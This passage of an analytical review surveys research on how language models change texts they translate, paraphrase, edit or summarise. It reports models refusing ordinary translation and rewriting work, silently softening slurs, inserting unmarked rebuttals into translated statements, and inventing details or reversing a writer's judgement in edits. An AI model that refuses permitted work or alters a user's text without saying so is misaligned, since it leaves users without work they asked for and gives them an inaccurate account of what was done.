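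A much weaker case involves a voicemail that Apple's software transcribed for Louise Littlejohn, a 66-year-old Scottish woman, in March 2025 (OECD, *Scottish Grandmother Receives Offensive Message due to Apple AI Transcription Error*, 2025). A garage had invited her to an event, but the transcript contained a question about whether she had been "able to have sex" and an insult beginning "piece of", the rest of which BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* replaces with asterisks.

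The BBC listened to the recording and suggests that the software may have transcribed the "sixth" of March as "sex". The insult appears just before "give me a call", where the caller said "feel free to", so that phrase was probably misheard too. The caller hadn't mentioned any group that the software could have associated with an insult. Apple declined to comment. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, pointed to the telephone line, the background noise and the caller's scripted delivery, and wondered why the product had no safeguard against such output.

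### From a slur to an attitude

Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the insults a model added varied with the language it was translating into. From the same English sentences, the same model produced about 250 times as many confirmed cases in Kinyarwanda as in simplified Chinese. In some languages, one or two categories of people accounted for most of the offensive translations, while in Yoruba and Luo the offensive word usually corresponded to "worst" in the template "I think ... are the worst". This variation suggests that the insults don't express the model's attitude to a group, since such an attitude should show in whatever language the model writes.

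A shortage of training data explains part of the added toxicity, since the languages with the most of it tend to be low-resource. It can't explain all of it, because Indonesian and Tswana are among the six worst languages but aren't low-resource, and the rate of added toxicity had no clear relationship with translation quality on ordinary text (a correlation of −0.06).

The quality of the training sentence pairs probably matters too. *No Language Left Behind* reports that many pairs with an offensive word on only one side were mismatched. The other side usually lacked the offensive content, and sometimes had a much milder version of it. Training a model to translate from the clean side to the offensive one teaches it to add insults.

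Costa-jussà and colleagues tested this explanation by training small translation models with and without such pairs. Removing every pair in which one side had more listed words than the other reduced ETOX's detections by 81% to 98% in the six languages with more than a few hundred detections, with little loss of translation quality. In Spanish, detections fell from 2,320 to 247. Removing only pairs that differed by at least two listed words had mixed results, and detections rose in Basque and Persian. The experiment is good evidence that many added insults come from faulty pairs, but it can't show what happened to insults outside the lists, because the same lists were used to filter the data and count the insults.

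Models also do badly in low-resource languages on tasks other than translation. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tried to provoke chat models into toxic answers in the languages of Singapore and found high rates in Tamil and Malay. When the prompt included two examples of the task, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave toxic answers to 42.81% of the Tamil prompts. The paper suggests that safety training is weaker in these languages. An insult in Tamil may therefore come from mismatched sentence pairs in a translation model's training data, or from too little post-training in a chat model. Neither cause has much to do with the model's view of the person insulted.

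A slur can still support a limited claim about a learned prior. The offensive translations of "gay" and "lesbian" suggest that the model often saw insulting words for gay people in its training text, and the WeChat slur suggests something similar about complaints. An attitude would be a disposition, so it should also appear in languages with plenty of good data, with several words for the same group, and in tasks other than translation. The Instagram insertion is worth testing this way because Arabic and English are both widely used and "terrorists" had no counterpart in the profile.

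## Moral comments, refusals and softened language

A model that adds a slur makes a text harsher than its author did, but chat models can also object to a text's harshness or tone it down. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an angry letter in which a resident calls the mayor a liar. The model might translate the letter and add that the accusation is unproven. It might decline and say that it doesn't want to spread insults. Or it might call the mayor "mistaken" without telling the user that it has softened the letter.

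Readers will take the added judgement for the resident's own words. A refusal leaves the user without a translation, but the user knows it is missing. Softening is the hardest to notice because the output looks like any other translation, and only someone who compares it with the source can see the change.

### A rebuttal inside a Russian statement

The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes all three behaviours in news translation. The post is undated but probably from about September 2023, since it appears on the blog of its author, Kalev Leetaru, soon after several posts about Meta's SeamlessM4T, which came out in August 2023. It doesn't name the models, though Leetaru's other posts from those weeks compare ChatGPT with Google's PaLM.

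Leetaru reports that models routinely refused to translate mainstream news stories, citing their developer's values. They also changed the tone of some texts, turning "Biden" into "US President Biden" and "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies". In more extreme cases, their versions of Kremlin statements praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin.

Models also added comments. In Leetaru's example, the Russian government says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. The translation includes this statement, followed by a sentence saying that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. Nothing marks the added sentence as a translator's note. An analyst searching a collection of translated speeches would conclude that the Russian government had admitted to lying.

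These examples come without rates, so they show at most that such outputs occurred. Leetaru writes that a model "might" translate the statement this way, so the wording seems to be an illustration rather than a real output. Some of the changes have innocent explanations. "US President Biden" spells out who Biden is, as human translators do for foreign readers. "President Biden's economic policies" is closer to softening, because it loses any mockery in the nickname.

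The rebuttal could come from either stage of training. Western newspapers often follow a Kremlin claim with a rebuttal, so a model could have learned the pairing from news, just as it could have learned to associate missiles with North Korea. Post-training may also have taught the model to correct falsehoods, which is useful when a chatbot answers questions but harmful when it translates. A researcher could compare the Russian statement with a false claim that newspapers would never correct, such as a wrong height for a local mountain. If the model has a general habit of correcting falsehoods, it should correct the height too.

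### Which texts models decline to translate

*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts refusals and comments in translations that eight language models produced for the 2024 WMT conference. The models are now old, but the study shows how much models of the same generation can differ.

| Model | Refusals and comments |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The most of any model, with slightly more comments than refusals |
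| Mistral Large | A moderate number, with a similar mix |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A moderate number, mostly refusals |
| Llama 3 70B, Command R+, Phi-3 Medium | Few, varying by language |
| GPT-4, Aya 23 | Almost none |

The models also refused for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more sensitive to harmful or copyrighted content, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large tended to refuse material that wasn't ordinary language, such as web addresses, emojis and code. Refusing such material has nothing to do with morals. Social media posts made up 68% of the refusals and news only 3%, but these shares aren't adjusted for how many texts of each kind were in the test.

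The comments were seldom moral. In 83% of cases, the model offered several translations, usually with hints about when each would fit. It did this mainly because very short sources gave it too little context to choose one. Counting every comment as editorialising would therefore greatly overestimate how often models moralise.

Refusals can also distort measures of translation quality. By an automatic score, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the best group for only two of the eight languages. When Briakou and colleagues left out every source text that had led any model to refuse or comment, the model was in the best group for six.

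Some refusals may not come from the model. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from March 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were asked to translate 997 sentences in every direction between English and four Slavic languages. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 109 cases (0.55%) and PaLM 2 in 23 (0.12%). The sentences that got no translation all touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, sex, manslaughter, drugs or explosives.

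The target language also mattered. The model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" correctly into Polish but returned an empty response for Czech. It included no explanation, but Kot and colleagues attribute the empty response to a content filter. If that filter was a separate program that checked the text, the empty response is evidence about the product and only weak evidence about the model's own dispositions.

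*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, used translation to help find abusive posts in 17 languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct hindered this by refusing to translate some of the posts. A version given further training on translation data refused less often in every language.

The researchers also checked a sample of the outputs that their software had flagged as refusals. All of those in Thai and German were refusals, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were, so the software overcounted refusals in some languages. The translation-tuned model produced a translation for every post in the sample.

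Newer general-purpose models don't necessarily refuse less. *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a talk at a symposium in Tilburg in July 2026, compared how Google Translate and three generations of Google's Gemini handled hateful lines from English film subtitles. Google Translate translated the lines into Italian without toning them down. Early versions of Gemini neutralised or deflected the hate speech, while the latest, from the Gemini 3 generation, refused to complete the task. The study was qualitative and gives no rates, but the comparison is useful because the company and the task stayed the same. Refusing also seems to help nobody here, since a hateful line in a film often belongs to a character the audience is meant to dislike.

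### Topics and targets that trigger refusal

Leetaru's follow-up post for the GDELT Project, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, lists subjects that models refused to translate far more often than others, including Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination. Like the earlier post, it gives no rates. A reader who relied on the translations would see less news about the groups that the models' safety training was probably supposed to protect.

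In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts from three English datasets, removing the toxicity but keeping the meaning. The user wants milder text, so this isn't a faithful-transformation task, and a model has even less reason to refuse it than to refuse a translation. The models still refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

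The count combines refusals with answers that rewrote the post but added moral advice. Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled the answers, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to strong.

Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, had the lowest refusal rate of the nine models on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), so no single figure seems to describe how readily it refuses. Im and colleagues suggest that the second dataset led to more refusals because its posts name many more social groups.

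Posts about some targets were refused more often than posts about others. This can be measured by dividing each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means the category was refused more often than average. The highest average ratios were 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Sexual orientation and race were also above 1, but gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81. In French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, political ideology was the most over-represented category.

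The religion result agrees with Leetaru's list, but the gender result doesn't fit what Leetaru reports about women's issues. The two findings on gender may not conflict, though, because a news report about discrimination is very different from a hateful post.

The ratios don't show that the name of the group causes the refusal. Refused posts were generally more toxic than average by an automatic score, and posts about nationality may be more hateful than posts about gender. Minimal pairs could separate these explanations. If a model rewrites an insult aimed at plumbers but declines the same insult aimed at Belgians, the target must affect whether it refuses.

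### How much a paraphrase softens

Counting refusals misses the cases in which a model does the task but changes the tone without saying so. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, measured these changes in paraphrases. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a large collection of web pages, for a total of 23,347.

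The July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each sentence three times. The prompt was "Paraphrase the following sentence", with no guidance on style and no request to remove offensive language. Of the 70,041 outputs, 232 were direct refusals, or about one in 300. This count does not show whether the model softened the language in the other outputs.

To measure softening, Ferrara and colleagues used a scale with four levels: 1 for formal or polite, 2 for informal, 3 for derogatory and 4 for taboo. Derogatory sentences insult a person or group, and taboo sentences contain profane or obscene language. The shift for a level is an average over all paraphrases of the sentences that started at that level:

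shift = average of (level of the paraphrase − level of the original)

A negative shift means that the paraphrases are milder. For example, one sentence in the study greets somebody with a homophobic slur and then asks, in crude words, whether receiving oral sex carries a risk of HIV. The three paraphrases were:

- "Hello, individual", followed by a question with the neutral term "oral sex".
- "Hey, individual", followed by the original crude wording.
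- "Hey there", followed by a question with "oral sex".

For example, if a rater puts the original at level 4 and the three paraphrases at levels 1, 4 and 2, the differences would be −3, 0 and −2. The average shift for this sentence would then be −5/3, or about −1.7.

The second paraphrase drops the slur but stays at level 4 because its wording is crude, so the shift doesn't reflect the removal of the insult. This is a weakness of the scale, which combines insults and obscenity in one measure even though a text can easily lose one and keep the other.

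For the main result, ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 original sentences and one paraphrase of each, without knowing which were which. The final ratings cover 2,269 of these 2,500 sentences.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal (2) | 51.8% | −0.38 |
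| Derogatory (3) | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo (4) | 15.6% | −1.7 |

About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became informal. Among derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite, and only about 3% became taboo.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the model changed nothing, because inconsistent ratings can only lower a sentence at level 4 and only raise one at level 1. But they should move about as many sentences up as down. Ferrara and colleagues tested for this symmetry and found that chance could hardly explain the excess of downward moves, so the softening is real, at least for this model and these sentences.

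Without human paraphrases of the same sentences, we can't tell how much of the softening is peculiar to the model. A careful person might also produce a shift as large as −1.7, because paraphrasing requires changing the words, and a slur has few synonyms that are equally offensive. People who paraphrase for school or work may also expect to tidy the text. The shift of −0.38 for informal sentences, which weren't offensive, suggests that the model was also making the language more formal in general.

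Automatic ratings would have been a poor substitute for the experts. When six open-weight language models rated the same sentences, their shifts for the taboo class ranged from −0.60 to −2.33, and their labels matched the experts' only 35% to 52% of the time. Several of the models gave an original and its paraphrase the same label even where the experts saw a clear difference, so a researcher relying on them might have missed much of the softening.

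### Did post-training put these habits there?

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to alignment techniques, such as training on human preferences, that teach models to avoid harmful language. They are probably right, but the study tested only one model, and only after post-training, so it can't establish the cause by itself.

People hardly ever greet each other with "Hello, individual". A model that only followed the patterns of ordinary text would be much more likely to write "Hey, man", or to repeat the slur. The use of "individual" is therefore some evidence that the model has learned to avoid the slur and substitute another word. Refusals that cite an AI company's values also suggest learned avoidance.

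Comparisons between differently trained systems also support this. Google Translate and Gemini come from the same company, but only Gemini toned down or refused the hateful subtitles. The two differ in much more than safety training, so the changes between generations of Gemini are more informative. Their shift from softening to refusal within a few years is easier to explain by changes in post-training or filtering than by changes in how people write about the targeted groups.

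*Translate, then Detect* comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its two versions of Llama share the same pretraining. Further training on translations removed most or all of the refusals that the researchers checked, so training after pretraining can override the tendency to refuse. This doesn't show where the tendency came from, because training on examples that always end in a translation would probably suppress refusals of any origin.

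We also don't know whether the tuned model softened the posts that it no longer refused. An automatic classifier applied to the English translations got better at recognising toxic posts in 11 of the 17 languages, but not in the other six. Softening could explain the lack of improvement in those six, but so could ordinary translation errors.

Some evidence suggests a cause other than post-training. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, studied a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had received very little alignment training. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The summaries repeatedly changed the values in the originals, including those in Australia's firearm policy.

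Summarizing gives a model more freedom than translating does, and Johnson and colleagues interpreted the outputs by hand. Even so, the finding means that a change in a text's values doesn't by itself show that post-training caused it. A model can also take on the outlook of the text it learned from, much of which was probably American in GPT-3's case.

Post-training therefore seems a good explanation for refusals and the removal of slurs, but a less certain one for the rebuttal of the Russian statement. A refusal or a deleted slur is weak evidence of what the model predicts people will write, because the model may well have given the slur a high probability before post-training lowered it. That earlier tendency may partly survive, since GPT-4o-mini kept the crude wording in one of the three paraphrases and replaced it in the other two.

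A researcher could test directly whether post-training makes models soften slurs by using a model released both with and without instruction tuning, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions would paraphrase Ferrara and colleagues' sentences. The untuned version would first need a few sample paraphrases that show the task and preserve the tone of their sources. The researcher could then compare the probability that each version gives to the original slur and to a milder word in the same place. If post-training causes the softening, the milder word should be more probable in the tuned version.

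### Is the model only following its developer's rules?

A softened paraphrase might reveal a company's policy and nothing about the model. We can partly check this for OpenAI, because it publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI's rules don't seem to call for softening. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version allowed a model to transform user-supplied text even when it contained restricted material, such as sensitive personal data. The only exception the summary mentions is sexual content involving minors.

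OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says that models should follow users' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe alternative. When a model can't carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly. A paraphrase that drops a slur without comment is hard to reconcile with this, whereas the user at least learns what happened from an open refusal.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness the foundation of its approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one,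 so OpenAI probably still wants models to be free to transform supplied text, as the earlier version allowed.

The new Spec gives some support for a milder translation. According to Newsroom America, its value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A model could treat removing a slur as a way to avoid harm. But translators are usually expected to keep the tone of the source, particularly in journalism or in court, where the insult itself may be what matters.

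All of these versions of the Spec are later than the GPT-4o-mini that Ferrara and colleagues tested, so we can't tell from them which rules applied to it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a gap between the published rules and a model's behaviour is unsurprising. The softening may be an unintended side effect of training the model to be inoffensive.

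Softening could be both OpenAI's policy and a disposition of the model, if training changed the weights so that the model avoids slurs in many kinds of prompt. It is weaker evidence of a disposition when the rule is outside the weights, in a separate filter or a hidden system message, because the same model would behave differently once the developer removed the filter or changed the message.

The objection does rule out some larger conclusions. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases don't show that the model disapproves of homophobia, since a model that had only learned to avoid a list of words would produce much the same output. One could test whether a model is only avoiding words by giving it sentences that are cruel but contain no offensive word, such as a polite suggestion that a colleague's children would be better off without him. A model that tends to make texts kinder in general should soften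 these too, while one that only avoids particular words should leave them unchanged.

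## Praise, neutrality and invented detail in edited text

Dropping an insult makes a text milder, and a model could go further and make the text flattering. Chat models are known to flatter users in conversation, for example by calling an ordinary question excellent or agreeing with a mistaken opinion. They have less opportunity to do this when editing or summarising, because the output isn't addressed to the user.

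Flattery could still enter the text itself. A model editing a cover letter might change "I managed a team" to "I successfully led a high-performing team", which praises the author. A model summarising an employee's appraisal might leave out the missed deadlines, which makes the employee look better. A model might also make the text more polite, as in the Italian translation that began a blunt demand with "Please".

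Few studies count added compliments or courtesies. Most measure a text's overall tone, its vocabulary or how much its meaning has changed. They can show whether edited text becomes more positive, but not whether the praise depends on who wrote it. A researcher could test that by asking for the same edit of "my cover letter" and of "a cover letter from someone I may not hire". Compliments that appeared only in the first would be flattery of the user. If they appeared in both, the model would more likely have learned that cover letters usually include them.

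### Eighty-six essays, revised twice

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of editing. It uses 86 short essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it, so the collection shows how the students themselves used the feedback.

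Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Claude model from Anthropic. (The paper calls the last one Claude Haiku 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in another.) Each model revised the essays under five instructions:

| Name in the paper | Wording |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
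| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, into an area of the plot where no student's essay lay. GPT-5-mini moved them furthest and Claude the least.

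The map alone can't show what the shared direction means. Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so making an essay more formal may move it on the map even if its argument stays the same. The map's axes are also the directions in which the essays vary most, so a change that all the models share is especially easy to see.

The models changed the vocabulary more than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision using a measure that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude averaged 0.476 for a general revision, and many of GPT-5-mini's essays scored above 0.7. In general revisions, the models used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. The students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than about 5%.

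Emotional language, both positive and negative, also increased. Using a dictionary that links English words to emotions, Abdulhai and colleagues found 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative words in the general revisions. Words associated with trust rose by 17% to 53%. They suggest that the models present arguments in more optimistic terms, but the increase in negative words makes this doubtful as a general description. Part of both increases may be a side effect of the style, because if a model removes pronouns and adds nouns and adjectives, a larger share of the words can carry an emotion.

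In two other parts of the study, the model had no source text to preserve. One is an experiment in which people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays, and the other is an analysis of peer reviews written by models.

### A reversed judgement and an invented car journey

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When told to revise the essay for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's judgement, and the sentence no longer makes sense because Claude kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. Claude also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can use the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

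A slip explains the reversal at least as well as enthusiasm for the technology does. Claude seems to have replaced the informal words "perks" and "cons" with their formal equivalents, "benefits" and "drawbacks", and put the new words in the wrong order. The added clause about advantages is harder to explain as a slip.

Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the edits pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but the longer examples they print are more mixed. One student began with an accident in which a roommate's friends hit a tree, and concluded that they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. GPT-5-mini kept the refusal to buy in all five versions, but in the general revision it added that the student supports the "continued development and careful integration" of the technology, which the draft doesn't say.

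The student's own revision argued that society should not popularise the cars at all, whereas GPT-5-mini's revision cautiously supported them. Both revisions state a clearer position than the draft does, so the expert had probably asked for one. The difference between them is better evidence of a tilt than a larger number of positive words would be, because both started from the same draft. A second essay, which firmly opposed the cars, still opposed them after GPT-5-mini's general revision.

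GPT-5-mini also invented details about the accident. The draft says only that the road was windy and slippery and that the friends were on their way to meet the author. In the general revision, the road is icy and the crash is partly due to impaired judgement. The "minimal" revision adds that the accident has haunted the author. The expansion describes how ordinary the trip felt, "laughing, distracted, in a rush", as if the author had been in the car.

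A request for more detail hardly justifies this invention, since the model couldn't have known what happened during the journey. But the invention fits the kind of text requested. Personal essays that open with an accident often describe its lasting effect on the writer, and a model could have learned this pattern from training on many of them. The added feelings are therefore plausible evidence of a learned expectation about personal essays, rather than of a tendency to flatter or to make text more neutral.

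### Towards the middle

If models generally tended to add praise, the texts they edit and summarise should become more positive on average. *CLEAR* (2025) tested this by having Meta's Llama 3.1 rewrite arguments to improve them. The tone became clearly more negative in 46% of cases, clearly more positive in 27%, and stayed about the same in the rest. Average positivity fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4% on the scale used.

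The average change in the same results was +629%, but the median was −15%. The average could easily mislead because the calculation divides each change by the positivity of the original text, so a small change to an almost neutral text can count as a very large one. *CLEAR* concludes that the model tends to move texts towards a neutral tone.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues looked for similar changes in summaries in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. The table gives the main changes for two of the models, as a share of all summaries.

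| Change of label | Interviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Interviews, Llama 3 8B | Reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reviews, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 1.9% | 2.3% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Negative to neutral | 11.2% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Neutral to negative | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were more positive than the original reviews in 7.9% of cases, including the few that went from negative to positive, and more negative in 8.1%. The summaries lost both praise and complaints. Among the interviews, changes into and out of neutral were closer to balanced, and inconsistent labelling alone could produce much of that pattern.

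A single label is also a crude description of a text with mixed opinions. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the summary counts as a distortion. But it seems fair for the summary to dwell on the tablet's faults, since the customer is returning it.

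Other researchers raised this problem in their published comments on *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, another version of the same paper. One of them also rejected the assumption that every part of an interview deserves equal attention, since summarising it would then be pointless. In reply, Alessa and colleagues added results for two newer models. The label changed in 42% of interview summaries by Google's Gemma 3 27B and 46% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, about twice the rate of the older models. Without human summaries for comparison, we can't tell whether the newer models distort more or just select more.

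### Changing only the person

A stronger design is to summarise pairs of texts that differ only in the person described. Both summaries will leave things out, but what they leave out shouldn't depend on whether the person is a man or a woman. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) makes a related distinction between bias in the article and bias that the summariser adds.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this design to real records of 617 older people receiving care in London. Each record had a male and a female version, and four models summarised both at six different lengths. Meta's Llama 3 8B showed no significant differences by gender. Google's Gemma 7B, also from 2024, did. Its summaries used certain words at quite different rates:

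| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |

Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described a woman with the same record as independent "despite her limitations" and able to look after herself. In another pair, it wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "health complications".

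This account is more favourable to the person described, but it could harm her. Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that makes a woman sound capable may leave her with less help. Rickman also found that Gemma's summaries were more positive about women on both measures of tone used in the main analysis.

Hardly any of this came from insertions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model named a condition missing from the record, 11 of them about women. Instead, Gemma mostly left out women's conditions or described them more vaguely. Omissions can therefore reveal a learned association just as additions can, but only through a comparison like this one. *Bias in News Summarization*, however, found that gender bias in summaries was often linked to invented content.

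Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found much more invented detail in summaries when they changed people's names. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, replaced each name with one from another country, and left the rest unchanged. In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described him as a former athlete from France who had won French titles, but the model wrote in its summary that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

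The two summarisers, BART from Meta and PEGASUS from Google, are much older and smaller than current chat models. Ladhak and colleagues counted how often a summary gave the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one stated in the text. They also tested BART before it was trained on summaries, by having it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country.

| Origin of the new name | Wrong nationality, BART | Wrong nationality, PEGASUS | Country guessed from the name, BART |
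|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |
| The Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |

The more strongly a model associated names with a nationality, the more often its summaries contained that nationality, with a rank correlation across countries of about 0.8 for both models. Inferring a learned prior from insertions requires evidence like this, where a separate task measured the prior and its results matched the insertions.

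Ladhak and colleagues also checked whether BART had memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names they used. With names from another source, the wrong nationality still appeared in 26% of summaries for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

A strong association between a name and a country isn't necessarily a prejudice. Ladhak and colleagues point out that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each closely tied to one country, whereas several countries share Swahili. Without other information, it is reasonable to guess that someone called Naoki Tsukahara is Japanese. The model's mistake was to keep the guess when the text contradicted it.

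The rest of the text did have some effect. A European name led to the wrong nationality in 21% of summaries when it replaced an Asian or African name, but in only 6% when it replaced an American or European one. Apparently BART was more likely to make the error when the name was unusual for the place described, such as a German name in a text about Japan rather than France.

Different training changed how often BART invented nationalities, but hardly changed which ones. The version in the table was trained on XSum, a collection of news summaries known to contain many details missing from the articles. Versions trained on cleaner collections invented nationalities less often. So did versions in which training adjusted only a small part of the model, where the overall rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7% with one method and 4.6% with another. Asian names remained the worst affected in all of these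 versions.

So BART may have learned from the example summaries that adding details is acceptable, while its earlier training determined which details it added. *AdvSumm* (2025) reuses the biographies to test a way of reducing bias. It contrasts these invented attributes with political framing, where the slant is spread across the word choices of a whole document. An invented nationality is easier to trace to an association because it is a single checkable fact.

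### But the user asked for changes

A model asked to improve or summarise a text is expected to change it, so one could object that only narrow instructions, such as "correct the grammar", can show what a model adds without being asked.

The objection is serious for the "minimal" revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues describe them as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The models followed that instruction, and the average vocabulary change was between 0.57 and 0.62, higher than Claude's average for a general revision.

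The grammar prompt is a much better test, and the results depend heavily on the feedback. When the models saw only the draft, the average movement on one set of embeddings was just 0.010 to 0.013. With the expert's comments included, it was about three times as large for Gemini and GPT-5-mini. Another set of embeddings allows a comparison between prompts, again without feedback:

| Model | Grammar | "Minimal" |
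|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |

The expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received them and was also asked to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions, so some of its additions may be attempts to follow the comments. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit of the essay opposing self-driving cars explains what hackers could do to a car. The student's revision added a paragraph about this too, so the expert had probably asked for one.

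The most striking claim about the study is that models change the meaning even when asked only to fix the grammar. That is therefore true mainly when they also have feedback about the content. The objection doesn't apply to Claude's reversed judgement, because no instruction to revise a text permits changing its conclusion about costs and benefits. But this is a single example, so it can't establish a tilt.

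Rickman made an even narrower request, asking Llama 3 to reproduce each care record exactly before swapping the genders. Encouragingly, the model copied the records almost word for word, though it corrected spelling and punctuation without being asked.

Other studies use instructions between these extremes. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had three models rewrite texts under twelve prompts meant to capture neutral rewriting, ranging from a plain request to rephrase a text to a request for "a more polished academic style". A more formal result would be informative after the plain request but not after the other, which asks for formality.

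*Voice Under Revision* (2026) examines the problem more directly and in newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model revised 300 personal stories under three prompts, which asked for a general improvement, a rewrite only, or an improvement that preserved the author's voice. The study measured 13 features of style, such as vocabulary variety and signs of informal language. All three models moved all 13 in the same direction.

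Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but left their direction largely the same. The objection is weak here, since the user had asked for the opposite of what happened. But this part of the result concerns style, and a more formal story can still report the same events. A better test of meaning might use the method in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which measures how rewriting a claim, sometimes only to fix its grammar, changes an automatic fact-checker's estimate that the evidence supports it.

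The objection largely doesn't apply to the studies that swap one attribute. An instruction to summarise may allow a model to drop a diagnosis, but not to drop it only for women or to introduce a new nationality. The objection applies more to the changes of tone that Alessa and colleagues counted, because a fair summary can have a different tone from its source. When they told the models not to alter the sentiment, the rate of these changes for Llama 3 8B fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. Either the model can't follow the instruction, or many of the counted changes aren't distortions.

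### When models from different companies agree

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all shift text towards formal, impersonal prose. If character means what sets one model apart from others, a shift they all share can't be evidence of it. The shift could still be a disposition of each model, since models can share dispositions.

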